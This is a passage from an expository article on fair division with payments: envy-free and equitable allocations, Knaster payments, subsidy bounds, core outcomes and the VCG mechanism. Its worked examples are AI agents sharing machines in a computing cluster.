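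Aziz's merging algorithm reaches a transfer-stable allocation from any starting point. It finds a pair of agents who violate the condition, moves the whole bundle from one to the other, repeats until no such pair is left, and then applies Knaster payments. Every move raises welfare, so the result is never worse than the starting allocation. A move that joins two non-empty bundles leaves one more agent with nothing, which can happen at most *n* − 1 times. Between such moves, bundles only pass to agents who have nothing and value them more than the current holder does. The number of moves therefore grows at most with the square of the number of agents. The agents can carry out the moves in pairs without a central planner.

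The algorithm's weakness is that it considers only two agents at a time. Suppose it starts with agent 2 holding *a* and agent 3 holding *b*, for a welfare of 9. Agent 1 values either machine alone at only 2, so welfare would fall if it took *a* from agent 2, who values it at 5, or *b* from agent 3, who values it at 4. Giving both machines to agent 2 or agent 3 would also lower welfare, since the pair is worth only 7 or 6 to them. The algorithm therefore stops at once, with agent 2 paying 2, agent 3 paying 1, and agent 1 receiving 3. The outcome is fair by both standards, but it leaves every agent with a utility of 3 when each could have had 4.

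The order of moves can also affect the final welfare. If agent 2 starts with *b* and agent 3 with *a*, agent 2 could take *a* and agent 1 could then take the pair, for a welfare of 12. But if agent 1 first takes *b*, agent 2 then takes *a*, and agent 3 takes *b* from agent 1, the algorithm stops at a welfare of 9. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because the allocation with welfare 9 would still be transfer-stable if agent 1 valued the pair at 1,000.

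Aziz expects that in practice, for instance when dividing delivery routes, most sensible and balanced allocations would already be transfer-stable. The algorithm would then only calculate payments, and the quality of the result would depend entirely on whoever proposed the starting allocation.

### When valuations are not superadditive

Without superadditivity, a maximum-welfare allocation may be impossible to make both envy-free and equitable. Aziz proves this with three agents and two items:

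| | {*a*} | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 99 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Welfare is highest, at 101, when agent 1 has *a* and agent 2 has *b*. To be as well off as agent 1, agent 2 must receive a payment 97 higher than agent 1's. But agent 1 values *b* at 10, so it would then prefer agent 2's package by 107 to 99. With this allocation, payments can either remove the envy or equalise the utilities, but not both.

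Giving both items to agent 1 lowers welfare only from 101 to 100 here and allows Knaster payments. The loss is much larger in the earlier example with two identical machines, where an equitable and envy-free outcome must give both to the first agent, which lowers welfare from 19 to 10. If each agent gets one machine instead, nobody is envious even without payments. Equalising their utilities would then mean paying the second agent 1 more than the first for holding an identical machine, only because the second agent benefits less from it. Giving up equitability seems the better choice in that case.

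Aziz concludes that superadditive valuations are a maximal class for which a maximum-welfare allocation can always be made envy-free and equitable. The three-agent example supports only part of this. All three of its valuations violate superadditivity, so it does not rule out adding some valuations to the class and keeping the guarantee. But with at least three agents, adding even one monotone valuation that is not superadditive breaks the guarantee.

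To prove this, suppose agent 1's valuation is not superadditive. Then there are two disjoint bundles *S* and *T* with *v*<sub>1</sub>(*S* ∪ *T*) < *v*<sub>1</sub>(*S*) + *v*<sub>1</sub>(*T*), so agent 1 values *T* less as an addition to *S* than on its own. Let agent 2 want only the complete bundle *T*, at a value *c* between agent 1's two values for it. Let agent 3 want only the items outside *S* and *T*, and value each very highly. Agents 2 and 3 both have superadditive valuations. Every maximum-welfare allocation gives *T* to agent 2, because *T* would add less than *c* to agent 1's value for *S*. But agent 1 values *T* on its own at more than *c*, so *T* does not go to the agent who values it most.

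Superadditivity is a strong assumption when machines are interchangeable. If any four machines are worth 10 to an agent, any eight must be worth at least 20, and any twelve at least 30. An agent with a single job to run eventually has enough machines, and after that its valuation is no longer superadditive, even if the machines are strong complements within the job. The assumption suits agents with long queues of work, or clusters too small to meet any agent's needs twice.

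### Groups of agents and price lists

An agent who envies no other individual may still belong to a group with a complaint. Lahaie and Parkes (2009), in *Fair Package Assignment*, study such groups where a single seller owns all the items and the buyers are agents with superadditive valuations. They use the core, a standard concept from cooperative game theory. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, defines the core for such sales as the set of outcomes where no group of parties could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. Only groups that include the seller matter, since nobody else has anything to sell.

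Lahaie and Parkes proved that every core outcome is envy-free when valuations are superadditive. The argument is similar to the lemma. Suppose agent *j* pays *q<sub>j</sub>* for its bundle *A<sub>j</sub>*. The seller and the other buyers could exclude *j*, keep their own bundles and give *A<sub>j</sub>* to agent *i*. By superadditivity, this would add at least *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) to their total value, and they would lose only *j*'s payment. They cannot gain from this in a core outcome, so *q<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*). Agent *i* would therefore at best break even if it bought *j*'s bundle at *j*'s price. Every agent in a core outcome at least breaks even, so *i* does not envy *j*.

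They also proved that core outcomes are coalition-fair, meaning that no group of agents would prefer what another group of the same size received. In the running example, if a cluster owner sells the machines, agent 1 buys both at a core price between 9 and 12. Below 9, the owner could earn more by selling to agents 2 and 3, who value *a* and *b* at 5 and 4. Envy-freeness alone would require a price of only 7.

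If the three agents own the cluster jointly and share the revenue equally, agent 1's net payment is 6 at a price of 9 and 8 at a price of 12. The core thus narrows the envy-free range for this payment from between 14/3 and 8 to between 6 and 8. When agent 1 makes a net payment of only 14/3, no single agent envies another, but agents 2 and 3 together envy agents 1 and 2, who jointly hold both machines for a net payment of 7/3. In that position, agents 2 and 3 would have 9 − 7/3 = 20/3 between them instead of 14/3.

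The result depends heavily on who owns the items. Maniyar looks for the most equal outcome in the core when an outside owner sells the items, keeps the revenue and counts as one of the parties. The analysis assumes that removing any group of buyers reduces welfare by at least the sum of the losses from removing each member alone. Under this condition, exactly one core outcome gives the poorest party, the two poorest together, the three poorest together and so on at least as much as any other core outcome does. Every party receives the same amount in this outcome, except that a buyer who adds less welfare than that amount receives only what it adds. The running example meets the condition. Agent 1 adds 3 and agents 2 and 3 add nothing, so the owner gets 9, agent 1 gets 3, and agents 2 and 3 get nothing, as they do in every core outcome. Knaster payments, which treat the machines as common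 property, would give each agent 4.

Lahaie and Parkes also showed that the core outcomes are exactly those that a public list of package prices, the same for every agent, can support. This means that at those prices, every agent gets a package it likes best, and the seller couldn't earn more by selling different packages. In the running example, the prices could be 5 for *a*, 4 for *b* and 10 for the pair.

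*Truth and Envy in Capacitated Allocation Games* (2010) notes that separate item prices are not always enough when valuations are superadditive. Suppose three agents want different pairs of machines, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}, and each values its pair at 3. Only one agent can be served, say the one that wants *a* and *b*. Nobody will pay for the leftover *c*, so its price must be zero. To keep the other two agents from buying, *a* and *b* must then cost at least 3 each, but the first agent won't pay 6 for the pair. The problem goes away if each agent can buy only one package and any package of two or more machines costs 3.

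In the simplest suitable price list, each bundle's price is its value to its holder. *Clearing Markets via Bundles* (2014) gives a short proof that, at these prices, no agent wants any other bundle or combination of bundles. If an agent valued some combination at more than its total price, giving that agent the combination would raise welfare. The revenue from these prices is *W*, and returning an equal share to every agent produces the Knaster payments.

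When valuations are not superadditive, both fairness and the common price list can fail. Lahaie and Parkes showed that superadditive valuations are a maximal class for which a common list of package prices is guaranteed to exist. In the example with two identical machines worth 10 and 9, the core includes an outcome in which the first agent pays 10 and the second pays nothing, so the first envies the second.

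Todo, Li and colleagues, in *Generalizing Envy-Freeness Toward Group of Agents*, found a case in which no payments satisfy everybody. Agent 1 can use only one machine and values the slow one at 2 and the fast one at slightly over 3. Agent 2 wants only the pair, at 3, and agent 3 wants only the fast machine, at 2. Welfare is highest when agent 1 has the slow machine and agent 3 has the fast one. Agents 1 and 3 must pay at least 3 in total, or agent 2 would rather have both machines at their combined price. Agent 3 will pay at most 2, so agent 1 must pay at least 1. Agent 1's utility is then at most 1, but it would get more than 1 from the fast machine at agent 3's price, so it envies agent 3.

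### Unequal entitlements

Principals often have unequal claims, for instance because one department paid for most of the cluster. Klein Elmalem, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?*, give each agent *i* an entitlement *w<sub>i</sub>*. An outcome is weighted envy-free if

(*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>*) / *w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ (*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *t<sub>j</sub>*) / *w<sub>j</sub>* for every pair *i* and *j*.

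An agent with ten times another's entitlement thus expects a package worth at least ten times as much.

When entitlements are equal, one can take any bundles and match them to agents in a way that payments can repair. Klein Elmalem and colleagues show that this can fail when entitlements differ. In their example, the entitlements are 1 and 10, and the valuations are additive:

| | Entitlement | Item *x* | Item *y* |
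|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose agent 1 has *x* and agent 2 has *y*. Agent 1 is satisfied only if *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 43 + 10*t*<sub>1</sub>, and agent 2 only if *t*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 92 + 10*t*<sub>1</sub>, so no payments satisfy both. The only other way to hand out these bundles is to swap them, and the conditions then become *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 65 + 10*t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 70 + 10*t*<sub>1</sub>, which are also incompatible. This happens because agent 2 divides the value of its own bundle by 10 but the value of agent 1's bundle by only 1, so even a modest item held by agent 1 looks like a large share to agent 2.

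Changing the bundles solves the problem. Agent 2 values both items more than agent 1 does, so the maximum-welfare allocation gives it both, for a welfare of 18. Agent 2 can then pay agent 1 about 1.64, which leaves agent 1 with a utility of 1.64 and agent 2 with 16.36, a ratio of 1 to 10. Agent 1 values agent 2's package at 12 − 1.64 = 10.36, or 1.04 per unit of entitlement, which is less than its own 1.64.

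Superadditivity guarantees that this works. Klein Elmalem and colleagues first extend the envy-graph theorem to show that payments can repair an allocation exactly when no reshuffling of its bundles raises the sum of the agents' values, with each value divided by the entitlement of the bundle's original holder. They then apply the lemma. If each bundle belongs to an agent who values it most, any reshuffling replaces that agent's value with one that is no higher, while the divisor stays the same. The sum therefore can't rise, so payments can repair the allocation.

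Knaster payments extend to this setting. If *w* is the sum of all entitlements, the transfers give agent *i* a utility of *w<sub>i</sub>W*/*w*. They are balanced, and the lemma rules out weighted envy as before. If agent 3's principal owned half of the cluster in the running example and the other two principals owned a quarter each, agent 1 would pay 9, agent 2 would receive 3 and agent 3 would receive 6.

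Without superadditivity, unequal entitlements can make it impossible for transfers to remove the envy from a maximum-welfare allocation. This never happens with equal entitlements. In a second example from Klein Elmalem and colleagues, the entitlements are 1 and 3, and each agent needs just one of two identical items. An item is worth 30 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. If each has one, agent 1 requires *t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 60 + 3*t*<sub>1</sub> and agent 2 requires *t*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 180 + 3*t*<sub>1</sub>, which cannot both hold. Transfers can remove the envy only if one agent gets both items, even though it has no use for the second. Klein Elmalem and colleagues could not determine whether, for general monotone valuations, there is always a weighted envy-free outcome whose allocation cannot be changed to help one agent without harming another.

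### Finding a good allocation

The guarantees assume that somebody can find a maximum-welfare allocation, which is hard when items are complements. Abraham, Babaioff and colleagues (2012) report in *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements* that even when each agent wants only one specific bundle, the best any fast algorithm can guarantee is roughly 1/√*m* of the maximum welfare, where *m* is the number of items. For 100 items, that is about a tenth. This limit holds unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

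These are worst cases, and complements in computing may be milder. Abraham and colleagues study valuations that consist of a value for each item plus a bonus for each complete group of up to *r* items. These valuations are all superadditive, and a fast algorithm can guarantee at least 1/*r* of the maximum welfare. If only pairs of machines earn a bonus, the guarantee is half the maximum, although finding the exact maximum is still NP-hard. If those pairs also form a known network that can be drawn without crossing lines, a fast algorithm can get as close to the maximum as desired. *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (2014) gives a similar guarantee of 1/(*k* + 1) of the maximum for a wider range of valuations, where *k* measures how strongly the items complement one another. But valuations that also include substitutes need not be superadditive, so Knaster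 payments may leave somebody envious.

When valuations are superadditive, Aziz's merging algorithm can turn an approximate allocation into an outcome that is exactly envy-free and equitable, with at least the same welfare. The approximation error only makes everyone's equal share smaller.

Another method needs no search. It gives every item to the agent with the highest value for the complete set, then applies Knaster payments, and it requires only one number from each agent. Aziz proved that the result is envy-free and equitable for all valuations, superadditive or not. Klein Elmalem and colleagues use the same allocation to guarantee weighted envy-freeness for all monotone valuations. It is also the best possible allocation in the running example.

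Giving every item to one agent can also waste most of the possible welfare. Suppose ten agents each need a different machine, worth 10 to its user and nothing to the others. If each gets its own machine, everyone has a utility of 10, and nobody is envious or has to pay. If one agent gets all ten machines, it can use only one, so total welfare is 10 and Knaster payments leave each agent with a utility of 1. This outcome satisfies both definitions of fairness, yet every agent gets a tenth of the utility it would have with its own machine. This is the worst case for monotone valuations. No agent's bundle can be worth more to it than the highest value any agent places on the complete set, so the method always achieves at least 1/*n* of the maximum welfare. Aziz adds that it may be physically impossible for one agent to take everything.

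A sensible compromise for superadditive valuations is to run the merging algorithm from a few starting points, compare the results with giving everything to one agent, and choose the allocation with the highest welfare. This takes little computation and avoids each method's worst results in the examples above. But it can still miss allocations in which an agent needs some machines from each of several others.

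Removing payments would not make the computation easier. Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values, is a popular objective for dividing items without payments because it favours allocations that leave nobody with very little. Bebchuk (2025) proved in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* that coming within any constant factor of the maximum Nash welfare is NP-hard, even if all agents but one have additive valuations. In the proof, the remaining agent wants complete sets of three items, and each further set multiplies its value by a huge factor.

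## How much money does it take, and who provides it?

When valuations are additive and no item is worth more than a dollar to anyone, subsidies of at most a dollar per agent can remove all envy, however many items there are. With superadditive valuations, a sponsor can have to pay far more, in the worst case almost *n* − 1 times the value of everything being divided. The same outcome takes much less money if the agents pay one another, but then at least one agent must have the money to pay the others.

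Halpern and Shah conjectured the additive result after testing over 100,000 synthetic problems and 3,000 real ones, and *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* proved it. Bounds for other valuations depend on an item's marginal value, the amount it adds to a bundle's value. *Towards Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Envy-freeable Allocations* (Kawase, Makino and colleagues, 2023) improved the bound for monotone valuations. The subsidies in the table are always enough if no item's marginal value (or, for an unwanted task, its marginal cost) ever exceeds a dollar.

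| Valuations | Most for one agent | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, goods only | 1 | *n* − 1 | *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* |
| Additive, goods and unwanted tasks | 1 | *n* − 1 | Lu and colleagues |
| Submodular, every marginal value 0 or 1 | 1 | *n* − 1 | *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* |
| Monotone | 2(*n* − 1) | 2(*n* − 1)² | *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* |
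| Monotone, or with tasks that an agent never wants | *n* − 1 | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | Kawase and colleagues |
| Monotone, three or more agents | *n* − 1.5 | (*n*² − *n* − 1)/2 | Kawase and colleagues |

For ten agents, the totals are 9 dollars in each of the first three rows, then 162, 45 and 44.5 dollars in the next three. The totals in the first three rows can't be lowered, because when there is a single item worth a dollar to everybody, the *n* − 1 agents who don't get it each need a dollar. That example is also the only lower bound that Kawase and colleagues knew of for monotone valuations, so the total that ten agents with such valuations need in the worst case could be anywhere from 9 to 44.5 dollars.

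These bounds apply only if one can choose the allocation. If every agent values each of *m* items at a dollar and one agent already has them all, each of the others needs *m* dollars to avoid envy.

### Matching in rounds

The additive result comes from a simple procedure. In each round, every agent gets one of the remaining items, and the procedure picks the assignment with the highest total value. If the last round has too few items, worthless dummy items make up the number. Suppose two agents have these values:

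| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the first round, giving *y* to agent 1 and *x* to agent 2 produces the highest total value, 1.7. In the second round, agent 1 gets *z* because it values *z* more. Agent 2 values its own item at 0.9 and agent 1's two items together at 1.0, so paying agent 2 a subsidy of 0.1 removes the only envy.

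Payments can always make the resulting allocation envy-free. This is because reshuffling the items within a round never raises the total value, so reshuffling the complete bundles doesn't either.

Lu and colleagues found a short proof of the remaining claim, that nobody needs more than a dollar. This means that no path in the envy graph weighs more than 1. For a path that ends at agent *k*, let *F<sub>t</sub>* be *k*'s highest value for any item still available at the start of round *t*. Suppose that in round *t* each earlier agent on the path instead took the next agent's item, and *k* took its favourite among the items left for later rounds, which is worth *F*<sub>*t*+1</sub> to it. The earlier agents' combined gain would be exactly what round *t* adds to the weight of the path, and *k* would lose at most *F<sub>t</sub>* − *F*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. Because the procedure chose the best assignment,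 the gain can't exceed the loss, so round *t* adds at most *F<sub>t</sub>* − *F*<sub>*t*+1</sub> to the path's weight. When we add up these bounds over all rounds, everything cancels except *F*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most a dollar.

In July 2026 Lu and colleagues extended the result to mixtures of goods and unwanted tasks, where one agent may want an item that another would pay to avoid. Their method attaches tasks to goods as long as some agent would still accept the combination, and never lets a combination become worth more than a dollar to anyone. If this uses up all the tasks, matching in rounds completes the allocation. If tasks remain but there are fewer of them than combinations, the method adds agents one at a time and adjusts the payments to accommodate each one. If there are at least as many remaining tasks as combinations, it rebundles the items so that a version of the matching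 procedure for tasks can complete the allocation.

For monotone valuations, the proofs start from an allocation in which removing some single item from a bundle would end another agent's envy of it. Nobody then envies anyone by more than a dollar, but envy can add up along a path of *n* − 1 arrows. Payments may also be unable to eliminate envy until we reassign the bundles among the agents to maximize total value. *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* allowed for the possibility that this reassignment doubles the weight of a path. Kawase and colleagues proved that it doesn't. The largest subsidy is at most *n* − 1 dollars, the second largest at most *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. The worst case is a chain in which each agent envies the next by a full dollar. With three or more agents, moving one item from the last agent in the chain to the first lowers the largest subsidy to at most *n* − 1.5.

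### Why these sums can mislead when items are complements

Every figure in the table is a multiple of the largest marginal value, and complements can make that unit as large as the value of an entire bundle. In the running example, machine *b* adds 10 to agent 1's value once agent 1 has machine *a*, so one unit is 10. The bound in the last row of the table is therefore a total subsidy of at most 2.5 units, or 25. That is too loose to be useful here, since giving both machines to agent 1 requires a subsidy of only 14, and giving one each to agents 2 and 3 requires only 2.

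An example adapted from Klein Elmalem and colleagues shows how large the payments can become. Four agents each want to run a model that needs all twenty machines in a cluster. The full set is worth 100 to agent 1 and 99 to each of the others, and any smaller set is worth nothing. The machines are useful only if one agent gets all of them, and payments can remove the envy only if that is agent 1. The other three then need 99 each, or 297 in total. As their value for the full set approaches 100, the total approaches 300, three times what the set is worth to agent 1. With *n* agents, it approaches *n* − 1 times that value. Monotone valuations never require a larger total, because giving everything to the agent who values it most never costs more than this.

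A sponsor could avoid paying anything by splitting up the machines so that every bundle is worthless and nobody envies anyone. Klein Elmalem and colleagues rule this out by requiring the allocation to create some value whenever that is possible. The table's bounds for monotone valuations don't require this, so a procedure that meets them could leave every machine useless.

This can't happen when valuations are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, proved that every envy-free outcome with balanced transfers then gives each agent at least 1/*n* of its value for the complete set. An envy-free agent values its own package, meaning its bundle plus its transfer, at least as much as the average package. Balanced transfers average zero, so the average package is worth the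 average of the bundles' separate values, which under subadditivity is at least 1/*n* of the value of the complete set. If the items are complements, the bundles' separate values may add up to zero.

A single valuable item can also make the unit large. *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* describes two agents who both value one of *m* items at *m* dollars and the rest at nothing, so the agent who doesn't get that item needs a payment of *m* dollars to avoid envy. Before relying on a bound of "one dollar each", a sponsor should therefore check the most that any single item could add to the value of an agent's bundle.

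### The price of maximum welfare

Insisting on maximum welfare can be very expensive even without complements. *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* proves that with two additive agents and *m* items worth at most $1 each, maximizing welfare can require a subsidy arbitrarily close to *m* dollars. Suppose a hundred machines are worth $1 each to agent 1 and $0.99 each to agent 2. Welfare is highest, at $100, when agent 1 gets them all, but agent 2 must then receive $99 to be free of envy. If each agent gets fifty machines, nobody is envious and welfare is $99.50, so the sponsor would have to pay $99 to raise welfare by $0.50.

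An even split is much worse when one agent has far better uses for the items. If one agent values every item at a dollar and the others value each at a few cents, matching in rounds still gives everyone about the same number of items, and most of the value is lost. Narayan and colleagues proved that large transfers are sometimes the only remedy. For any target share α of the maximum welfare above 1/*n*, there are additive valuations for which every envy-free outcome that meets the target has total transfers of at least

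¼(α − 1/*n*)²*m*,

where the total counts both what agents pay and what they receive. For ten agents, a thousand items and a target of 60%, this is 62.5 dollars, and it grows in proportion to the number of items. Requiring all agents to value the complete set equally doesn't remove the problem. It only raises the share of welfare that small transfers can guarantee from 1/*n* to roughly 1/√*n*.

A group with additive valuations can guarantee more welfare by allowing larger transfers. In a method from Narayan and colleagues, each agent first gets just enough of its maximum-welfare bundle to reach a share α of that bundle's value, and rounds of matching then distribute the remaining items. Total transfers are at most *n*(α*B* + 2), where *B* is the highest value that any agent has for its maximum-welfare bundle. For monotone valuations, the corresponding guarantee reaches only a third of the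 maximum welfare. In both cases, transfers are measured in units of the largest marginal value.

The conflict is milder if the aim is high Nash welfare and each agent's utility now includes money, because giving money to the worst-off agent raises Nash welfare. Suppose a large machine is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2, while a small one is worth 0.5 to agent 1 and almost nothing to agent 2. Without payments, Nash welfare is highest, at 0.5, when agent 2 gets the large machine. But no payments can make that allocation envy-free, because swapping the machines would slightly raise the total value. If agent 1 instead gets the large machine and pays 0.25 to agent 2, their utilities are 0.75 and about 0.25. Neither agent envies the other, and Nash welfare is about 0.43.

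Narayan and colleagues proved that for all monotone valuations, some envy-free outcome with balanced transfers reaches at least 69% of the highest Nash welfare possible without transfers. With additive valuations, total transfers of at most 2*n*² dollars are enough for this, and a fast algorithm can guarantee about 24%. The guarantee is trivial for the twenty machines, because every allocation without transfers leaves at least three agents with nothing, which makes the benchmark zero.

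### A sponsor or the agents themselves

Narayan and colleagues prefer transfers to subsidies because they think it is usually unrealistic to expect an outsider to fund the division, whereas transfers need only the consent of agents already taking part. Each agent also pays much less than a sponsor would. If the agents convert the smallest subsidies into balanced transfers, none of them pays more than the sponsor's bill divided by *n*.

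For the twenty machines, instead of the sponsor paying 297, agent 1 pays 74.25 and each of the other agents receives 24.75. Agent 1 still has a utility of 25.75 after paying. When valuations are additive and no item is worth more than a dollar, no agent has to pay a dollar or more.

Unequal entitlements widen the gap. Suppose two agents want the twenty machines, which are worth 100 to the first and 99 to the second, but the second has ten times the entitlement. The first agent must get the machines, and if it pays nothing, the second needs a subsidy of 10 × 99 = 990. If the first agent pays the second 90 instead, neither has weighted envy. For additive valuations and whole-number entitlements, Klein Elmalem and colleagues allocate items in rounds, giving each agent as many items per round as its entitlement. The total subsidy is then at most the sum of the entitlements minus the smallest,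 after dividing them all by their greatest common divisor. With entitlements of 1 and 10, that is at most 10 dollars.

An AI agent can normally spend only what its principal has given it, so the agent with the best use for the machines may have no money to pay the others. Let *L* be the total of the smallest subsidies, and suppose that no agent can pay more than *M*. A sponsor must contribute *L* − *nM*, or nothing if this is negative, because each extra dollar that agents can pay lets every agent's transfer fall by a dollar. If agent 1 has 50 to spend on the twenty machines, the sponsor's contribution falls from 297 to 97. Agent 1 pays 50, and the other three receive 49 each.

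A loan may be cheaper still. If the 100 is revenue that agent 1's principal will earn, somebody could lend agent 1 the 74.25 and be repaid later. A loan doesn't work if the 100 only measures how much the principal cares about a result that earns no money. In that case, a cluster operator could give every agent 74.25 in credits, and agent 1 could pass its credits on to the others, who would then have 99 each. The credits would have to be worth their face value to the agents who end up with them, so the operator would still bear the full cost of 297.

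### Finding the cheapest outcome, and what to do when money is short

It is easy to compute the smallest subsidies for a given allocation, but hard to find the allocation that needs the least. Even for two agents with identical additive valuations, finding it would reveal whether the items can be split into two groups of equal value, which is an NP-complete problem. Halpern and Shah proved that the task is NP-hard even if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent. Their result applies when no item may go to an agent who values it at 0 if another values it at 1. According to Klein Elmalem and colleagues, Caragiannis and Ioannidis showed that an algorithm can come as close to the minimum as desired for a fixed number of agents, though more accuracy takes more time, and that even a good approximation is hard to find if the number of agents can grow. Klein Elmalem and colleagues find the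 exact minimum quickly when the items are identical and each adds the same amount to an agent's value, even if the agents have unequal entitlements.

A budget may also be too small for any acceptable envy-free outcome. Klein Elmalem and colleagues consider partners who dissolve a business with limited cash left over. They aim for a weaker form of fairness and give a fast algorithm that divides the items and the cash together. No such algorithm existed before, even for partners with equal entitlements.

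A simpler approach is to pay every agent the same fraction of its smallest subsidy. In the envy graph, *i*'s envy of *j* is at most ℓ(*i*) − ℓ(*j*), the difference between their smallest subsidies. If the sponsor pays a fraction *s* of each subsidy, the remaining envy is at most 1 − *s* times that difference. A sponsor with half the money needed can therefore limit everyone's envy to half of the largest subsidy. In the additive case with one-dollar items, that limit is at most 50 cents.

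In the running example, a sponsor with 7 instead of 14 could give both machines to agent 1 and pay agents 2 and 3 half their full subsidies, or 3.5 each. Agent 2 would still envy agent 1 by 3.5, and agent 3 would envy agent 1 by 2.5. If agent 1 can pay 7/3, that payment and the sponsor's 7 are enough to remove all envy. Otherwise, the sponsor can give one machine each to agents 2 and 3, which requires only 2 in subsidies.

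### Items that arrive one at a time

The bounds above assume that all the items are available at the start. Machine time often isn't, because each hour is lost if nobody uses it as it comes. When items arrive over time, the subsidy needed can grow with the number of items, even for two agents with additive valuations.

Suppose ten machine-hours arrive one at a time, and agent 1 values each at $1. Agent 2 values the first at $0.9999, the second at $0.9998 and the third at $0.9996, with the gap between the two agents doubling each time. The supply could stop after any hour, so payments must be able to make the allocation envy-free at every stage. The first hour has to go to agent 1, who values it more. If agent 2 got a later hour while agent 1 had all the earlier ones, swapping their bundles would raise the total value, because the newest gap is larger than all the earlier gaps combined. Agent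 1 must therefore get every hour, and agent 2 needs a subsidy of about $9.90. With *m* hours and a small enough first gap, the subsidy can come as close to *m* dollars as one likes. If all ten hours had been known in advance, matching in rounds would have kept the subsidy to at most $1.

An operator could reduce the cost by selling or assigning hours in weekly batches, a week ahead, and using matching in rounds on each batch. With additive valuations, the weight of a path is the sum of its weights in the separate batches, so each agent needs a payment of at most a dollar per week, however many hours are allocated.

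## Can payments also make agents report their valuations truthfully?

The payments described so far depend on what the agents report, and an agent can gain by lying. In the running example, agent 1 values the two machines together at 12 and pays 8 for them under Knaster payments, which leaves every agent with a utility of 4. If agent 1 instead reports a value just over 9, it still gets both machines, because agents 2 and 3 could produce only 5 + 4 = 9 with them. But the agents then share a reported welfare of about 9 instead of 12, so agent 1 pays about 6 and has a utility of about 6, while the other two get about 3 each instead of 4. The outcome is still envy-free, so a check for envy would not reveal the lie.

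Payments can remove this incentive. When valuations are superadditive, the VCG mechanism makes truthful reporting every agent's best choice, maximizes welfare and leaves nobody envious. But it can't return all the money it collects to the agents. For general valuations, no mechanism guarantees all three properties.

### When lying pays

Agent 1's lie is risky. If agent 1 had reported 8.9, agents 2 and 3 would have received the machines, leaving agent 1 with 3 instead of the 4 it gets by telling the truth. Fragnelli and Marina (2009), in *Strategic Manipulations and Collusions in Knaster Procedure*, note that an agent can gain or lose by reporting falsely. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) point out that the usual definition of truthfulness implicitly assumes that a manipulator knows the other reports or is willing to gamble on them. They discuss a weaker standard from Bu, Song and Tao,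 which rules out only lies that sometimes help and never hurt.

Knaster payments meet the weaker standard when there is a single item. An agent that understates its value may lose an item it would have been better off buying. Overstating never helps, since the agent either pays more than necessary or wins an item that costs it too much. This may be enough for heirs dividing one estate, but it is less reassuring for agents that divide the same cluster every night, because each can learn roughly what the others will report.

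An agent doesn't need exact knowledge to gain. Suppose two agents want one machine, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If one agent always reports two thirds of its value, the other's best response is to do the same. To see this, let an agent with value *v* report as if its value were *x*. It wins with probability *x*/10 and then pays *x*/3. When it loses, it receives a third of the other agent's value. Its expected utility is

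(2*vx* − *x*²)/20 + 5/3,

which is highest when *x* = *v*.

Since both agents understate their values by the same fraction, the machine still goes to whoever values it more, and no welfare is lost. But the payment is a third lower than it would be with truthful reports. If the values are 9 and 8, the winner pays 3 instead of 4.5. The loser values the winner's package at 8 − 3 = 5 and has only 3 in cash, so it envies the winner.

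Other payment rules reward exaggeration. The smallest subsidies in the running example are 0, 7 and 7, because agent 2 reports that the pair is worth 7 to it. If agent 2 reported 11 instead, agent 1 would still get the machines, but agents 2 and 3 would receive 11 each, and the sponsor's bill would rise from 14 to 22.

### The VCG mechanism

The mechanism takes its name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It has four steps:

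1. Every agent reports a valuation.
2. The mechanism picks an allocation *A* with the highest reported welfare.
3. For each agent *i*, it calculates *W*<sub>−*i*</sub>, the highest welfare the other agents could have reached if *i* had not taken part.
4. Agent *i* pays *q<sub>i</sub>* = *W*<sub>−*i*</sub> − Σ *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*), where the sum covers all agents except *i*. This is the loss that its presence causes the others.

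In the running example, agent 1 gets both machines, and the prices are:

| | Others' best welfare without this agent | Others' welfare with it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Agent 1 has a utility of 12 − 9 = 3, and the other two have nothing.

To see why lying can't help, subtract agent *i*'s price from the value of its bundle. Its utility is

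*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + Σ *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) − *W*<sub>−*i*</sub>.

Agent *i* cannot affect the last term. The rest is total welfare, measured by *i*'s true valuation and the others' reports, which the mechanism maximizes if *i* reports truthfully. Telling the truth is therefore best whatever the others report. In the example, agent 1 pays 9 whether it reports 12 or 9.5, and it gets nothing if it reports less than 9.

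Feldman and Lai, in *Mechanisms and impossibilities for truthful, envy-free allocations*, mention that truthful mechanisms have the further advantage of not favouring sophisticated agents. This could matter a lot when the agents run on models of different ability. Under Knaster payments, a model that better predicts its rivals' reports can pay less for the same bundle.

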